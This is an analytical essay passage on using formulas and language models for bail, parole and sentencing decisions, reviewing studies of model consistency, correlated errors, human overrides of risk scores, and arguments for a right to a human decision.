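Blair-Stanek and Van Durme ran the most direct test of repeatability in law, using 500 US federal appeals in which one judge had dissented. OpenAI's o1 model condensed each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, and changed the names so that other models would be less likely to recognise the case. The researchers then asked three models which side should win, asking each question 20 times with identical text and a temperature of zero.

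| Model | Questions with mixed answers | Answers agreeing with the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.4% | 46.4% |

A question counts as mixed even if only one of the 20 answers differed, so the first column overstates how often a lawyer who asked twice would get two different answers. Two runs on the same question can disagree at most about half the time, so the rate of disagreement across all 500 questions can't be much above 5% for Claude, 22% for GPT-4o or 25% for Gemini. The researchers also tried o1 itself, whose temperature they could not lower, on 50 of the questions, and it gave mixed answers to 14.

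A legal expert compared pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in any. The answers conflicted only because they gave the arguments different weight, as a conscientious judge might on another day.

These appeals were hard by design, since human judges had disagreed about every one. Models seem much more consistent when rules determine the answer. Posner's lecture describes an experiment on choice of law, which means deciding which jurisdiction's law applies. Human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made plain errors, while the AI models applied the rules with complete consistency and no mistakes.

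In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. The models were far less noisy than the people but applied rules more rigidly. Their consistency is an advantage where the law has firm rules. Discretionary parole has fewer firm rules, and many of its cases may be more like the divided appeals.

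Studies disagree about whether rewording a question changes a model's judgment. The law professor Jonathan Choi, quoted in Arbel and Hoffman's *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), found models' legal judgments "highly sensitive to prompt phrasing, output processing methods, and choice of model". Some of Choi's rewordings changed the question quite a lot, but *Prompting from the bench* (2025) kept the literal content as constant as possible and still found the models unstable on questions about the ordinary meaning of words.

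Arbel and Hoffman got more consistent answers from language models. They removed a term from real contracts and asked models and people to predict what it had been. The models were right 88% of the time, compared with 59% for experienced lawyers, and different models with different prompts kept giving the same answer. But the models' accuracy fell to about 60% where the parties had agreed on something unusual. They still beat every human group on those contracts, but the drop suggests that much of their consistency comes from predicting what is usual. A prisoner with an unusual history might benefit less from that consistency.

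An average can stay stable while many individual decisions change. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 non-legal prompts, then repeated the comparison with the same version at temperature zero. The total score moved by about one point, but the outcome changed on 21.2% of the prompts. A parole board that checked only its overall release rate could miss this kind of instability.

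Using a model only to summarise files would not avoid inconsistency. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a model extracted legal issues and citations from tax judgments, and its citations differed between two runs about as much as they differed from human annotators' lists.

The legal studies that name their models mostly used ones from 2024 and 2025. Newer models may well be more consistent, since *When Noise Fabricates Bias* found that more recent or larger models tended to be less affected by untidy text. But nobody seems to have repeated the test of 500 appeals on models that courts could buy now.

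### Agreement with people, with the law and with later events

A model can agree with past human decisions, apply the law correctly, or correctly predict who will reoffend. Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at the others.

*Machine Learning Models in Parole Decision-Making* (2026), a pilot study in the journal *Criminal Justice Policy Review*, compared recommendations from Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini with human decisions in 150 cases involving sexual, drug-related and violent offences. Because the human decisions were the standard, a model would score higher by repeating the decision-makers' mistakes than by avoiding them. New York's parole board could apparently have released far more people at the same arrest rate, so close agreement with a board is not clearly a strength. The sample is also small, so an agreement rate across all 150 cases has a margin of error of up to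 8 percentage points either way, or about 14 points for one type of offence if the three types were equally common.

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared the sentences that GPT, Gemini and Claude gave in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence, with those of 123 retired judges. The models' sentences varied less and were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. The paper argues that the models' sentences are therefore closer to any plausible correct sentence than the judges' were.

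That doesn't follow. In case 1 of the earlier worked example, the judges gave 2, 4 and 6 years, and the correct sentence was 3. A model that always gave 5 years would be one year from the judges' average of 4, closer than the judges' typical distance of 1.6 years. But the model's squared error would be 4, compared with an average of 3.67 for the judges. A consistent model near the judges' average can still do worse than they do if it errs in the same direction. The finding about consistency is more convincing, although it compares a few models with 123 people. It shows that replacing many judges with one model would reduce disagreement, not that a model is more consistent than a single judge.

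The best-known experiment on whether a language model's judgments agree with the law is Posner and Saran's *Judge AI* (2025). They gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier study, and varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, as with law students who had done the same task. The judges showed the opposite pattern, and changing the prompt did not make GPT-4o decide more like them.

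If the judges all respond to sympathy in the same way, their response is a shared policy, not noise, and someone who dislikes the policy should call it bias. Posner doubts that people want strict rule-following from a court, and asked his audience whether they would want law students as judges.

Accuracy about reoffending matters most for bail, and the results on it are poor. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested only one language model, the freely available Llama3. They gave it the same facts about each Dane County defendant that the PSA uses and asked whether to impose cash bail. They chose a setting that always returns the same output for the same prompt, so Llama3 had no occasion noise. Its decisions still imposed needless cash bail substantially more often than the judge's did, with no clear reduction in releases that ended in a new arrest. As with the PSA, the problem may be a harsh threshold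 rather than how the model ranks defendants.

*AgenticSimLaw* (2026) reports how accurately several older models predicted reoffending in a sample of 100 people. Claude 3.5 Haiku was right 34% of the time with one prompt and 71% with another that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Even the 71% is unimpressive, because two columns of the published counts appear to be swapped, and after correcting for that, the model put all 100 people in the same category, which was correct for 71 of them. GPT-4o mini did the same with that prompt.

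*Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) tested whether a language model's general knowledge about crime could help predict reoffending, using data about defendants assigned to different judges. The model's predictions explained nothing about reoffending beyond what the recorded facts did. This is weak evidence against the models, because the recorded facts also predicted little in that dataset.

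### What averaging can and can't remove

Noise in a language model is at least easy to measure. The Second Circuit exercise took six weeks and the cooperation of fifty judges, while Blair-Stanek and Van Durme collected 10,000 answers from each of their three models. A model that starts each run afresh also can't recognise a repeated case, whereas researchers testing people constantly have to worry that they will.

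The same repetition can reduce the noise. Suppose a model recommends release in 70% of its runs on one file. Two runs will disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). If the board takes the majority of 25 runs, it will get a recommendation for release about 98% of the time, and two such majorities will disagree about 3% of the time. If the runs split evenly, the majority is still a coin toss, but the board learns that the case is close and can look at it more carefully. Posner wants people to decide such cases: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

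Averaging leaves any consistent error in place. Say a model's sentences for one offender vary by about six months between runs and are twelve months too long on average. The average of nine runs varies by only two months (6/√9) but is still twelve months too long, so the mean squared error falls only from 180 to 148. *The Coin Flip Judge?* found that models' preference for whichever answer comes first also survived repeated trials. Testers can correct for that preference by showing the answers in both orders, but they can't do the same for a bias they don't know about.

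Combining different models helps if they make different mistakes. If *k* models are equally noisy and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the variance of their average is *ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*k* times the variance of one model. With a correlation of 0.7, the average of three models has 80% of the variance of one, and adding more models can't bring it below 70%.

Models' errors may be highly correlated. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested language models on 84 non-legal grading tasks on which a specialised model had been confidently wrong. The language models gave the same wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts (96%), compared with the roughly half expected from their usual grading tendencies.

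The 500 appeals suggest something similar. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each agreed with the courts slightly more than half the time. If their disagreements with the courts had been unrelated, they would have agreed with each other about 50% of the time, but they agreed 79% of the time. This may be because their training was similar, or because o1's summaries made one side look stronger than it did in court. Either way, a panel of these models would often have disagreed unanimously with the court, and a judge would have learned little from its agreement about who was right.

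## Does a human final say make decisions more accurate?

Courts almost always let a person reject a score, and people often defend this power by saying it makes decisions more accurate. On this view, judges know things the formula doesn't, notice when its data are wrong, and don't all make the same mistake. Any of these claims could be true without the others. Whether a defendant has a right to a human decision is a separate question.

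### The broken leg

Meehl, the psychologist who compared experts with formulas, also gave the best-known argument for overruling a formula. If a formula predicts a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, someone who knows that he broke his leg this morning should ignore the formula.

A broken leg is rare, so the people who built the formula probably had no data on it. It is also obvious, since nobody who sees the plaster cast will dispute it, and decisive, because it cuts the chance from 90% to almost zero.

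Most of what judges notice in court is less like the broken-leg example. Remorse, for instance, is common, and nobody knows how much it changes the odds of a new arrest. A threat to a witness in the courtroom is much closer to the example. The near-blindness of Calvin Alexander, the Louisiana prisoner who lost his parole hearing, is also much closer, although a board would still need some reason to think it makes his kind of offence much less likely. If a fact is common enough to appear in the data, the developers can add it to the formula and find out how much weight it deserves.

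In 1989 Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust argued that people who are free to overrule a formula find too many broken legs. Even a low rate of false alarms can cancel the benefit of spotting real exceptions. Suppose a formula is right in 700 of 1,000 cases. It is wrong in all 20 cases with a real broken leg, and the judge spots every one. But the judge also wrongly sees an exception in 5% of the other 980 cases. The formula was right in about 35 of those 49 cases and wrong in about 14. By reversing all 69 decisions, the judge corrects about 34 errors and introduces about 35. This judge overrides the formula in only 7% of cases, while the judges in the mid-Atlantic bail study did so in 18%.

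### The break-even rule

A judge with no useful private information does more damage. If such a judge reverses 300 of the 1,000 decisions at random, about 210 of the reversed decisions will have been right and 90 wrong. Accuracy falls from 70% to 58% (700 − 210 + 90 = 580).

In general, if a judge reverses a share *m* of all decisions, and the formula was wrong in a share *w* of those, accuracy changes by:

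*m* × (2*w* − 1)

This is positive only if *w* is above 50%. The formula in the example is wrong in 30% of cases, so the judge has to find a group of cases where it is wrong more than half the time. A judge who overrides 300 cases in which the formula is wrong 45% of the time has some skill at spotting its errors, but would correct 135 decisions and spoil 165, lowering accuracy from 70% to 67%.

The rule assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If they aren't, the break-even point depends on the direction of the override. A judge who thinks a needless detention is twice as bad as a bad release needs to be 67% sure that the formula is wrong before detaining against its advice, but only 33% sure before releasing against it. If the judge thinks a needless detention is only a quarter as bad, the figures are 20% for detaining and 80% for releasing.

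A minority of the mid-Atlantic judges passed the test, so private information can justify overrides, but for most of them it didn't. Laboratory studies have found similar results. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe an experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen in which people who saw a formula's recommendation predicted better than people who didn't, but clearly worse than the formula. That supports showing people the score, but not letting their answer replace it.

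Angelova and colleagues cite medical evidence on both sides. One study of patients with an irregular heartbeat found that differences in how patients respond to treatment could not justify most of their doctors' departures from the guidelines. In another, doctors and their close relatives followed medication guidelines less often than other patients did, perhaps because they knew more. A bail judge with less than five minutes for a stranger's case lacks the detailed knowledge and strong incentive to take care that doctors have when choosing their own medicine.

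### Wrong data and outdated formulas

Manchanda and colleagues don't want formulas to replace judges, partly because a defendant needs someone to turn to when a formula uses the wrong facts. They say such errors should be rare but aren't, and they found several when they read Harris County's files.

The defendant is the person most likely to notice a wrong fact. Suppose a Kentucky defendant scores 14 on the old points table, which is "high risk", and 2 of those points are for a court date he missed because he was in another county's jail. Once he says so and somebody checks it, an official whose only power is to correct the entry and recalculate the total would get 12, which is "moderate". He would then be in the same category as every other defendant with 12 points. Fixing this kind of error therefore requires a hearing and the power to correct the record, which is much narrower than the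 power to reject the score.

The flight experiment on automation bias suggests that officials who see only a file and a score are less dependable. The child-welfare screeners whose computer showed some wrong scores are an encouraging exception, because they rejected mistakes without simply ignoring the tool. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova found that the screeners' decisions moved closer to the tool's assessments after the agency introduced it.

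An outdated formula is a different problem, because no single case reveals it. Suppose a formula gives a group of defendants a 30% chance of a new arrest, but conditions have changed and the true rate is now 20%. If a judge releases 40 of them in a year, the formula predicts 12 arrests and the judge sees about 8, a difference that could easily be chance. If an analyst looks at 1,000 such cases from the whole county, the formula predicts 300 arrests and the analyst finds about 200, a difference too large to be chance. Someone must have the authority to refit or suspend the formula when this happens, but that authority doesn't require a judge to have the final say in each case.

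A court might make more accurate decisions by letting the formula decide most cases and having people review only the exceptions. In the broken-leg example, most of the judge's mistakes came from the 980 ordinary cases because there were so many of them. If a filter sent the judge all 20 real exceptions but only one in ten of the ordinary cases, false alarms would fall from 49 to about 5, and accuracy would rise from 70% to nearly 72%. Even if the filter missed half of the real exceptions, the court would be slightly more accurate than the formula alone.

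Choosing the filter is difficult. An appeal relies on people to recognise an error and complain, which is hard without a lawyer. It also takes time, which the person may have to spend in jail. Someone released by mistake has no reason to appeal, so only the prosecution could raise that error.

If the tool flags cases for review, its supplier gains influence over which cases people look at. *Algorithmic Advice, Human Review, and Shared Liability* (Yang, 2025) models a supplier that shares the losses from wrong decisions with a human decision-maker, who must spend resources to open a review. The supplier does best by designing its advice around the point at which the decision-maker would open a review, and doesn't pass on every difference in risk. Cases that should be decided in opposite ways can then come with the same advice. A court would be wise to write its own rule for flagging cases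 and to have judges review a random sample of the unflagged ones.

### Uniform error

The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argued in 2022 that an arbitrary decision by one employer or lender usually doesn't wrong the person it rejects. They saw a wrong when every employer uses the same flawed algorithm, because it shuts the same people out everywhere, even if it is accurate on the whole. This worry is realistic in hiring. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) reports that more than 60% of the Fortune 100 companies and eight of the ten largest US federal agencies use the same service to screen résumés.

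The argument fits parole well, because many prisoners go before a board more than once. Suppose each panel has a 0.3 probability of wrongly refusing a prisoner who ought to be released. If the panels' errors are independent, only 2.7% of such prisoners (0.3³) are refused at three hearings in a row. A formula that wrongly refuses 30% of them, and whose inputs don't change, refuses the same 30% every time. The federal parole score of 1981 had fixed inputs of this kind. Its six factors all described the prisoner's life up to the offence, so nothing he did in prison could improve the score.

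Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, give the fullest reply. They point out that if 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will go without one, and using varied algorithms only changes which ten. They concede that the result is different if everyone above a fixed score gets a job, because a person assessed by several algorithms has several chances to reach that score. Bail and parole are closer to the second case, since no law fixes the number of releases, although jail crowding may do so in practice. Their main reply is therefore weaker for courts than for employers.

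Human errors are also correlated, which weakens the argument for variation. Suppose half of the prisoners who deserve release make a poor impression. Each panel refuses these prisoners with probability 0.5 and the other half with probability 0.1. The average probability of refusal is still 0.3, but the share refused three times rises from 2.7% to 6.3%. That share would rise further if each panel read the previous panel's reasons.

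Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, measured how often different decision-makers fail on the same case. In one test, three commercial systems for recognising spoken commands had error rates of about 22%, 26% and 47%. All three failed on 12.9% of the recordings, compared with the 2.7% expected if their errors were unrelated. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) proposes measuring this overlap by dividing the observed rate by the expected one, which gives almost 5 here. Using several suppliers therefore protects less than one might hope. New versions may not help much either. When one system improved, only about 10% of the improvement was on items that all its rivals got wrong, although these made up 27% of the items it could have improved on.

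Toups and colleagues also compared two dermatologists with two models on 656 pictures of skin lesions. The dermatologists tended to be right and wrong about the same pictures, more so than the models did. This comparison is small and from another field, but it is a reason not to assume that two people's opinions are independent. The models' tendency to succeed or fail together was strongest for patients with the darkest skin, while the dermatologists' tendency did not differ significantly by skin tone.

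Repeated hearings also release dangerous people. Suppose 100 prisoners ought to go free and 100 ought to stay, and a panel or a formula is wrong 30% of the time in each group. The table shows how many mistakes three ways of deciding would lead to if the panels decide independently.

| | Wrongly kept | Wrongly released | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unchanging formula | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Release at the first favourable hearing of three | 2.7 | 65.7 | 68.4 |
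| Majority vote of three panels | 21.6 | 21.6 | 43.2 |

The repeated hearings release an additional 27 harmless prisoners and 36 dangerous ones. This is better only if keeping a harmless prisoner is at least 1.3 times as bad as releasing a dangerous one, and a board that believed this could also change its formula to release more prisoners. The majority vote on the same three judgments makes far fewer mistakes. Variation between judgments improves accuracy when someone combines them, but does so much less reliably when a prisoner keeps getting new hearings until one is favourable.

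Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, show that variation can help even when nobody deliberately combines opinions. In their model, two firms hire one after the other, and each can use its own algorithm or a more accurate one that both share. Each may prefer the shared algorithm, yet the two people they hire can be worse on average than if both firms had used their own, because two independent assessments contain more information than one. This result doesn't apply to bail, where judges aren't competing for the same defendants and each defendant normally gets one decision. It might apply to a parole board with a limited number of places in supervised housing.

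Decisions can also vary without people making them. Creel's preferred remedy is for firms to add some randomness to their algorithms. A parole board could similarly pick one of several equally accurate formulas at random for each hearing. Uniform errors also have an advantage over scattered ones, because a single rule is easier to examine and correct. Hedden and Raghavan note that discrimination is easier to trace when every outcome comes from one algorithm's ranking.

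### Ways to limit overrides

If some overrides help and most don't, a court could try to keep the useful ones. The evidence suggests several ways to do this, though courts have tested few of them.

One option is to let only judges with a good record override the formula. Angelova and colleagues found that judges' performance tends to persist. Judges predicted from earlier cases to be one point worse than the formula were on average about 0.7 points worse in later ones. Judges were 2.4 points worse than the formula on average, with the weaker group 3.5 points worse and the better group 1.5 points better, so the weaker group must have handled nearly four-fifths of the cases. A rough estimate from these figures is that the misconduct rate would have been 2.7 points lower if the weaker group had followed the formula and the better group had kept its discretion. Making every judge follow the formula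 would have lowered the rate by 2.4 points, so letting the better judges override it lowers the rate by only another 0.3 points.

Even the 0.3 may be too high, because it comes from the same data used to sort the judges. The researchers put a judge in the better group if the probability of doing worse than the formula was below 90%, so some judges in that group probably do worse than the formula. Courts would also need a lot of cases per judge, since the test of persistence used the 54 judges with at least 100 cases in each half of the data. A new judge could build up a record by writing down a decision in each case before the formula's recommendation took effect. Parole boards would find this harder, because their members decide in panels.

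Another option is to allow overrides in one direction only. The mid-Atlantic data support letting judges release defendants the formula would detain, but not detain those it would release. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would miss court or be rearrested if released, compared with 13.8% of those the formula would release. This implies a rate of roughly 19% for the riskiest 16%, whom the formula would detain, although a small error in either estimate would move that figure by several points. So even a judge who released someone from that group at random had about a four-in-five chance of being right. Detaining the whole group makes sense only if a bad release is more than about four times as bad as a needless detention.

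Overrides towards detention look much worse. When the weaker judges detained more low-risk people after a shocking case, misconduct among those they released did not detectably change. The researchers estimate that releasing everyone would free about 1,950 more people a year and recover about $58 million in earnings and government benefits. A ban on detention overrides would achieve less, because courts would still detain some people on the formula's recommendation. It would also stop a judge from detaining a defendant who threatens a witness, so the court would need a short list of plain facts that still justify detention.

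Louisiana's parole law works in the opposite direction, since the board can overrule a low rating but not a moderate one. Under the break-even rule, this makes sense only if the legislature thinks a bad release is far worse than a needless year in prison and the people the board refuses really are dangerous.

A court could also ration overrides. In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) model a caseworker who may depart from a standing rule only a fixed number of times. The best policy is to use an override when the gain from it is larger than the value of saving it. With two cases left and one override, that value is the expected gain from the last case. Suppose half of all cases offer no gain and the rest offer 10 on average, so the value of saving the override is 5. If the nonzero gains all lie between 8 and 12, the caseworker should use the override at the first opportunity.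 If nine in ten of them are 2 and the tenth is 82, the average is still 10, but the caseworker should pass up a gain of 2 and save the override for the last case.

Broken legs are like the second case, so judges on a tight budget might learn to save overrides for them. In St. Louis's homelessness services, however, Pokharel and colleagues found that caseworkers made the most exceptions on Mondays and early in the financial year, although staffing and intake schedules could explain this. Their model also assumes that caseworkers can see how much an override would gain and that overrides never do harm. Both assumptions are disputed for judges. A judge who has used up the budget by November also can't override the formula for a defendant with a real broken leg in December.

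An easier option is to require written reasons, as the US Parole Commission did for decisions outside its grid. A later reader can then check whether the fact cited was true and whether the score already included it. If the same sound reason keeps appearing, the developers can add it to the formula. But a judge can nearly always find a reason, and Kentucky accepted a couple of words over the phone. A requirement that nobody enforces may discourage good overrides as much as bad ones. A legislature that mainly wants more lenient decisions may not need to restrict judges at all, since Albright found that a lenient recommendation had a large effect in marginal cases even though judges could easily reject it.

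A second reader would remove more false alarms. Suppose the judge in the broken-leg example needs a colleague's agreement to reverse the formula. The colleague reads the file without knowing the judge's view, recognises 18 of the 20 real exceptions and, if their errors are independent, shares only two or three of the 49 false alarms. The court then gets about 17 more cases right than the formula would alone. If the colleague shares half of the false alarms, as people with similar training might, the gain falls to 7 or 8 cases. The colleague reads only 69 files in either case.

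The effect of requiring agreement depends on which decision needs it. Louisiana's board must be unanimous to release a prisoner, so each extra member is another person who can mistakenly block a release. If each of three members independently refuses 10% of the prisoners who ought to go free, the panel refuses 27% of them.

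## Is a person owed a human decision?

Most judges seem to predict worse when they overrule a formula, but there are reasons besides accuracy to want a person to decide. A defendant is owed a trial even if the evidence against him is overwhelming. A prisoner might likewise be owed a decision by a person, even if a formula would predict his conduct better. Huq notes in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that European law has taken up this idea and that American criminal law is moving the same way, although nobody has defined the right precisely.

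### Desert, mercy and change

Sentencing judges and parole boards have to weigh what offenders deserve and their rehabilitation as well as their risk, and even deciding how much risk justifies detention is a moral choice. If a formula can't answer moral questions, a person has to decide. Solove and Matsumi (2023) hold a version of this view in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*. They argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, so they reject the common claim that human decisions are so flawed that machines are bound to be an improvement.

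The best reply is that officials can answer the moral questions in advance and in public. A legislature could declare how bad it thinks a needless detention is compared with a bad release, and so set one threshold for every judge. Voters could then object to the threshold, which they can't do when a judge never states it. The federal sentencing guidelines do something similar for deserved punishment. This reply seems right for the risk threshold, and it also works for deserved punishment as far as people can agree on how to rank offences.

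It works less well for mercy. In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) argue that a humane legal system depends on mercy and that nobody could automate it, even in principle. If a statute released every prisoner who is over 70 and nearly blind, Calvin Alexander, the Louisiana prisoner who lost his parole hearing because of his risk rating, would have a right to release, and nobody would be showing him mercy. Mercy in this sense means being more lenient than the rules require, so somebody has to be free to depart from them.

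Mercy justifies giving a human the final say, but a narrower one than most judges have now. Mercy can only make an outcome milder, so it gives a judge no reason to detain someone the formula would release. The person who grants mercy doesn't have to be the trial judge, since presidents and governors have long been able to pardon people or shorten their sentences.

Mercy also brings back some noise, because one judge will show it where another wouldn't. This noise is easier to defend than most, since people who aren't shown mercy still get what the rule gives everybody. It is much harder to defend if judges show mercy mostly to people of one race, and the racial gap in Kentucky's overrides is a reason to worry that they might.

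Remorse is a doubtful case. A judge may think that a remorseful offender deserves less punishment, whether or not remorse predicts anything. But the legal scholar Susan Bandes reviewed the research in 2016 and found no evidence that people can judge remorse accurately in a courtroom, so lighter sentences may go to the offenders who display remorse best.

Most of the evidence on whether formulas reflect how a prisoner has changed comes from Louisiana. According to ProPublica, the state's TIGER score is based mostly on facts from a prisoner's past, such as age at first arrest, work history and earlier parole revocations, and includes nothing about what he has done in prison to rehabilitate himself. Pearl Wise, who sat on the parole board until 2023, thinks prisoners deserve a chance to show that they have changed.

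Alonzo Allen got that opportunity in 2021. The warden told the board that Allen had kept taking classes after he could no longer earn time off his sentence for them. When ProPublica spoke to him almost four years later, Allen was sober and driving a truck full time. His success doesn't prove the moderate rating was wrong, since many people with a moderate risk never reoffend.

This complaint is mainly about a formula with fixed inputs, so Louisiana could meet much of it by adding completed courses and disciplinary records, with weights taken from the data. Some evidence of change, such as a warden's account of how a man deals with other people, can't be reduced to entries on a form. Whether a board can tell good evidence of that kind from bad is again a question about accuracy.

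### Forty in a hundred

Experts told ProPublica that a tool like TIGER can predict that 40 out of 100 people will reoffend but can't identify which 40. Many people find this a decisive objection to keeping someone in prison because of a score. They would say that justice requires treating each prisoner as an individual, and a score only describes the group he belongs to.

The standard reply, which the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer gave in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), is that individual judgments rest on generalisations too. Allen's board had never seen him live outside prison after taking those classes. If its members thought the classes made him a better risk, they were relying on their beliefs about other people who had taken classes.

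A hearing still judges a prisoner as a member of a group, though a smaller one. Suppose a formula gives each of 100 prisoners a 40% risk of reoffending, and a hearing shows that half of them have solid plans for work and housing. Perhaps 20% of that half would reoffend, and 60% of the others. The board now knows more, but 10 of the 50 with good plans will still reoffend, and 20 of the 50 without them won't. If the plans do help predict reoffending, a clerk could record them and a formula could use them.

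The philosopher Benjamin Eidelson has a version of the argument that this reply does not answer. He thinks treating people as individuals means giving proper weight to evidence of how they have shaped their own lives. On this view, a formula can use group statistics, but it goes wrong if it counts a man's circumstances against him and ignores his choices. Megan Stevenson, the economist who studied Kentucky's bail law, made a related point to ProPublica about TIGER's use of work history. People from poor areas have fewer job opportunities, so in her view the tool in effect makes them less eligible for parole than wealthier people.

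This is a strong objection to some of TIGER's inputs. But a parole board can hold a thin work history against a prisoner just as easily, and nobody could look up how much weight the board gave it. Someone who accepts Eidelson's view should want a say over what goes into the formula, and a chance for the prisoner to add evidence.

### Judges who could be judged

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, argue that in a democracy, the people who pass judgment should be open to judgment in turn. Their main example is the criminal jury, where a juror who convicts a neighbour knows that she could one day stand trial herself. They accept that this reciprocity was not, in any strong sense, why juries came about. Because a machine can't be a defendant, they conclude that some judgments should stay with people even if machines become demonstrably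 better at them.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) replies in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* that role-reversibility is valuable for the ends it serves, and that a system with AI judges might achieve those ends in other ways. For example, if the aim is to stop judges from being cruel to people whose position they will never share, a legislature could limit what a machine may impose. The legislators would also be subject to their own formula if they were arrested.

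The argument suits juries better than parole boards. Governor Jeff Landry appointed five of the seven members of Louisiana's board. Any of them could in theory end up in prison, but it is hard to imagine them in the place of Alexander, who left school in the fourth grade to help support his family and can't read or write.

Still, a better formula would not refute this argument, because Brennan-Marquez and Henderson already grant that the machine may be better. Their opponents can instead point to the results of keeping human decisions, which in the mid-Atlantic bail study were about 24 extra missed court dates or arrests per 1,000 people released. Some voters might accept that for the sake of self-government, but it is hard to see why they should have to accept it in every kind of case. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson themselves speak of preserving only "certain spheres of human judgment".

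### A hearing

The argument that people are owed a human decision because they are owed a hearing goes back to two legal theorists, according to *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022). Lon Fuller thought adjudication is distinctive because the person affected can take part by presenting proofs and reasoned arguments. Jeremy Waldron thinks a legal system respects people by treating them as having their own view of how a rule applies to them. If people have a right to make an argument, and a formula can't respond to one, a formula alone can't give them what they are owed.

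Pleading with a points table is useless because nothing the prisoner says can change the total. He needs a listener who can act on what he says. An official with no power to reject the score could still do a good deal, for instance by correcting a wrong entry or recording a new job offer, but could not agree that the rule shouldn't apply to this prisoner. Anyone who thinks a hearing must include that possibility is asking for mercy as well as a hearing.

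Having a human decide doesn't guarantee that the person will be heard either. Some parole boards never meet the prisoner, and the mid-Atlantic judges had generally made up their minds before their brief hearings began.

### Reasons

"We have no idea of how they come up with these scores", Alexander told ProPublica in answers that a fellow prisoner wrote down for him. It seems fair that a man who stays in prison should learn why, in terms he can check and dispute. A judge can explain a decision, and if no one can explain a formula's score, that is a reason to leave the decision with the judge.

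But a judge's explanation may not describe what caused the decision. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed experiments in which people confidently attributed their behaviour to things that had not influenced it and failed to mention things that had. The mid-Atlantic judges who became harsher after a shocking case presumably didn't cite that case as their reason for detaining the next defendant. With a published points table, the explanation and the cause are the same, so a defendant can see exactly which facts raised his score.

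That advantage disappears if the formula is secret. Mystal (2026), in *What Happens When 'Your Honor' Is a Robot?*, complains that nobody can examine a company's private AI product or challenge its reasoning on appeal, while the company can change it secretly. Mystal, who writes for The Nation, also describes human courts as deeply biased against black Americans. His objection is a good one against COMPAS and commercial language models, but it doesn't apply to the Public Safety Assessment, because anyone can read its inputs and scoring.

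Even a published table can show a prisoner only how he got his score, not why that score should keep him in prison. The officials who decided what the score would lead to owe him that explanation as well.

Having a language model draft the reasons for a person to sign may be worse than either. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses such a plan for disputed unemployment benefits in Nevada. A generative AI tool would read the hearing transcript and the documents, then write an analysis and a recommended ruling, which a human referee would review and either sign or revise. The plan was to cut the work on a ruling from three hours to five minutes. A claimant would get reasons that didn't come from a published rule and that the referee had barely had time to check.

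### Someone to answer for the decision

People sometimes defend human authority by saying that somebody must answer for a decision to lock a person up. They argue that a person has to make the decision because nobody can question, blame or dismiss a formula.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish gave the best-known reply in 2019. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In her account, a person with only nominal control over an automated system can become a "moral crumple zone", who takes the blame when the system fails, protecting its reputation and its makers. The Nevada referee could easily end up in this position. A referee who disagreed with the draft would have to revise it, and the state agency would then investigate the discrepancy, so signing would be easier. The referee would still be the person named on the ruling if it later proved wrong.

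Tech Policy Press's *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* points to the same weakness in European law, which gives people a right to human intervention without guidance on how to judge the quality of the review. Albright suggests that an algorithm's recommendation may also shield the judge who follows it from blame.

Louisiana took human judgment out of many of these decisions, and it became difficult to get anyone to answer for them. The corrections department declined several interview requests from ProPublica, and Patrick McMath, the state senator who wrote the bill, also declined to be interviewed. Board policy kept members from discussing the use of the score. Keith Nordyke, one of the tool's creators, did talk, and said its whole purpose had been to stop people from returning to prison.

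Even so, the legislature and Governor Landry are clearly responsible, because they passed and signed the law. They can also repeal it, which no referee or parole board member could do. The argument therefore supports having a named official who knows how the formula works, has to defend it in public and can suspend it. A person who signs each decision adds little unless they have the time and the power to decide differently.

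### How fair people think automated judges are

The argument from legitimacy depends on facts about public opinion. People obey the law partly because they think it treats them fairly. If they think automated judges are unfair, automation could make them less likely to obey it, however accurate the decisions are. Public opinion may also affect whether a right to a human decision comes to exist, since Shany (2023) lists broad political support among past justifications for new human rights.

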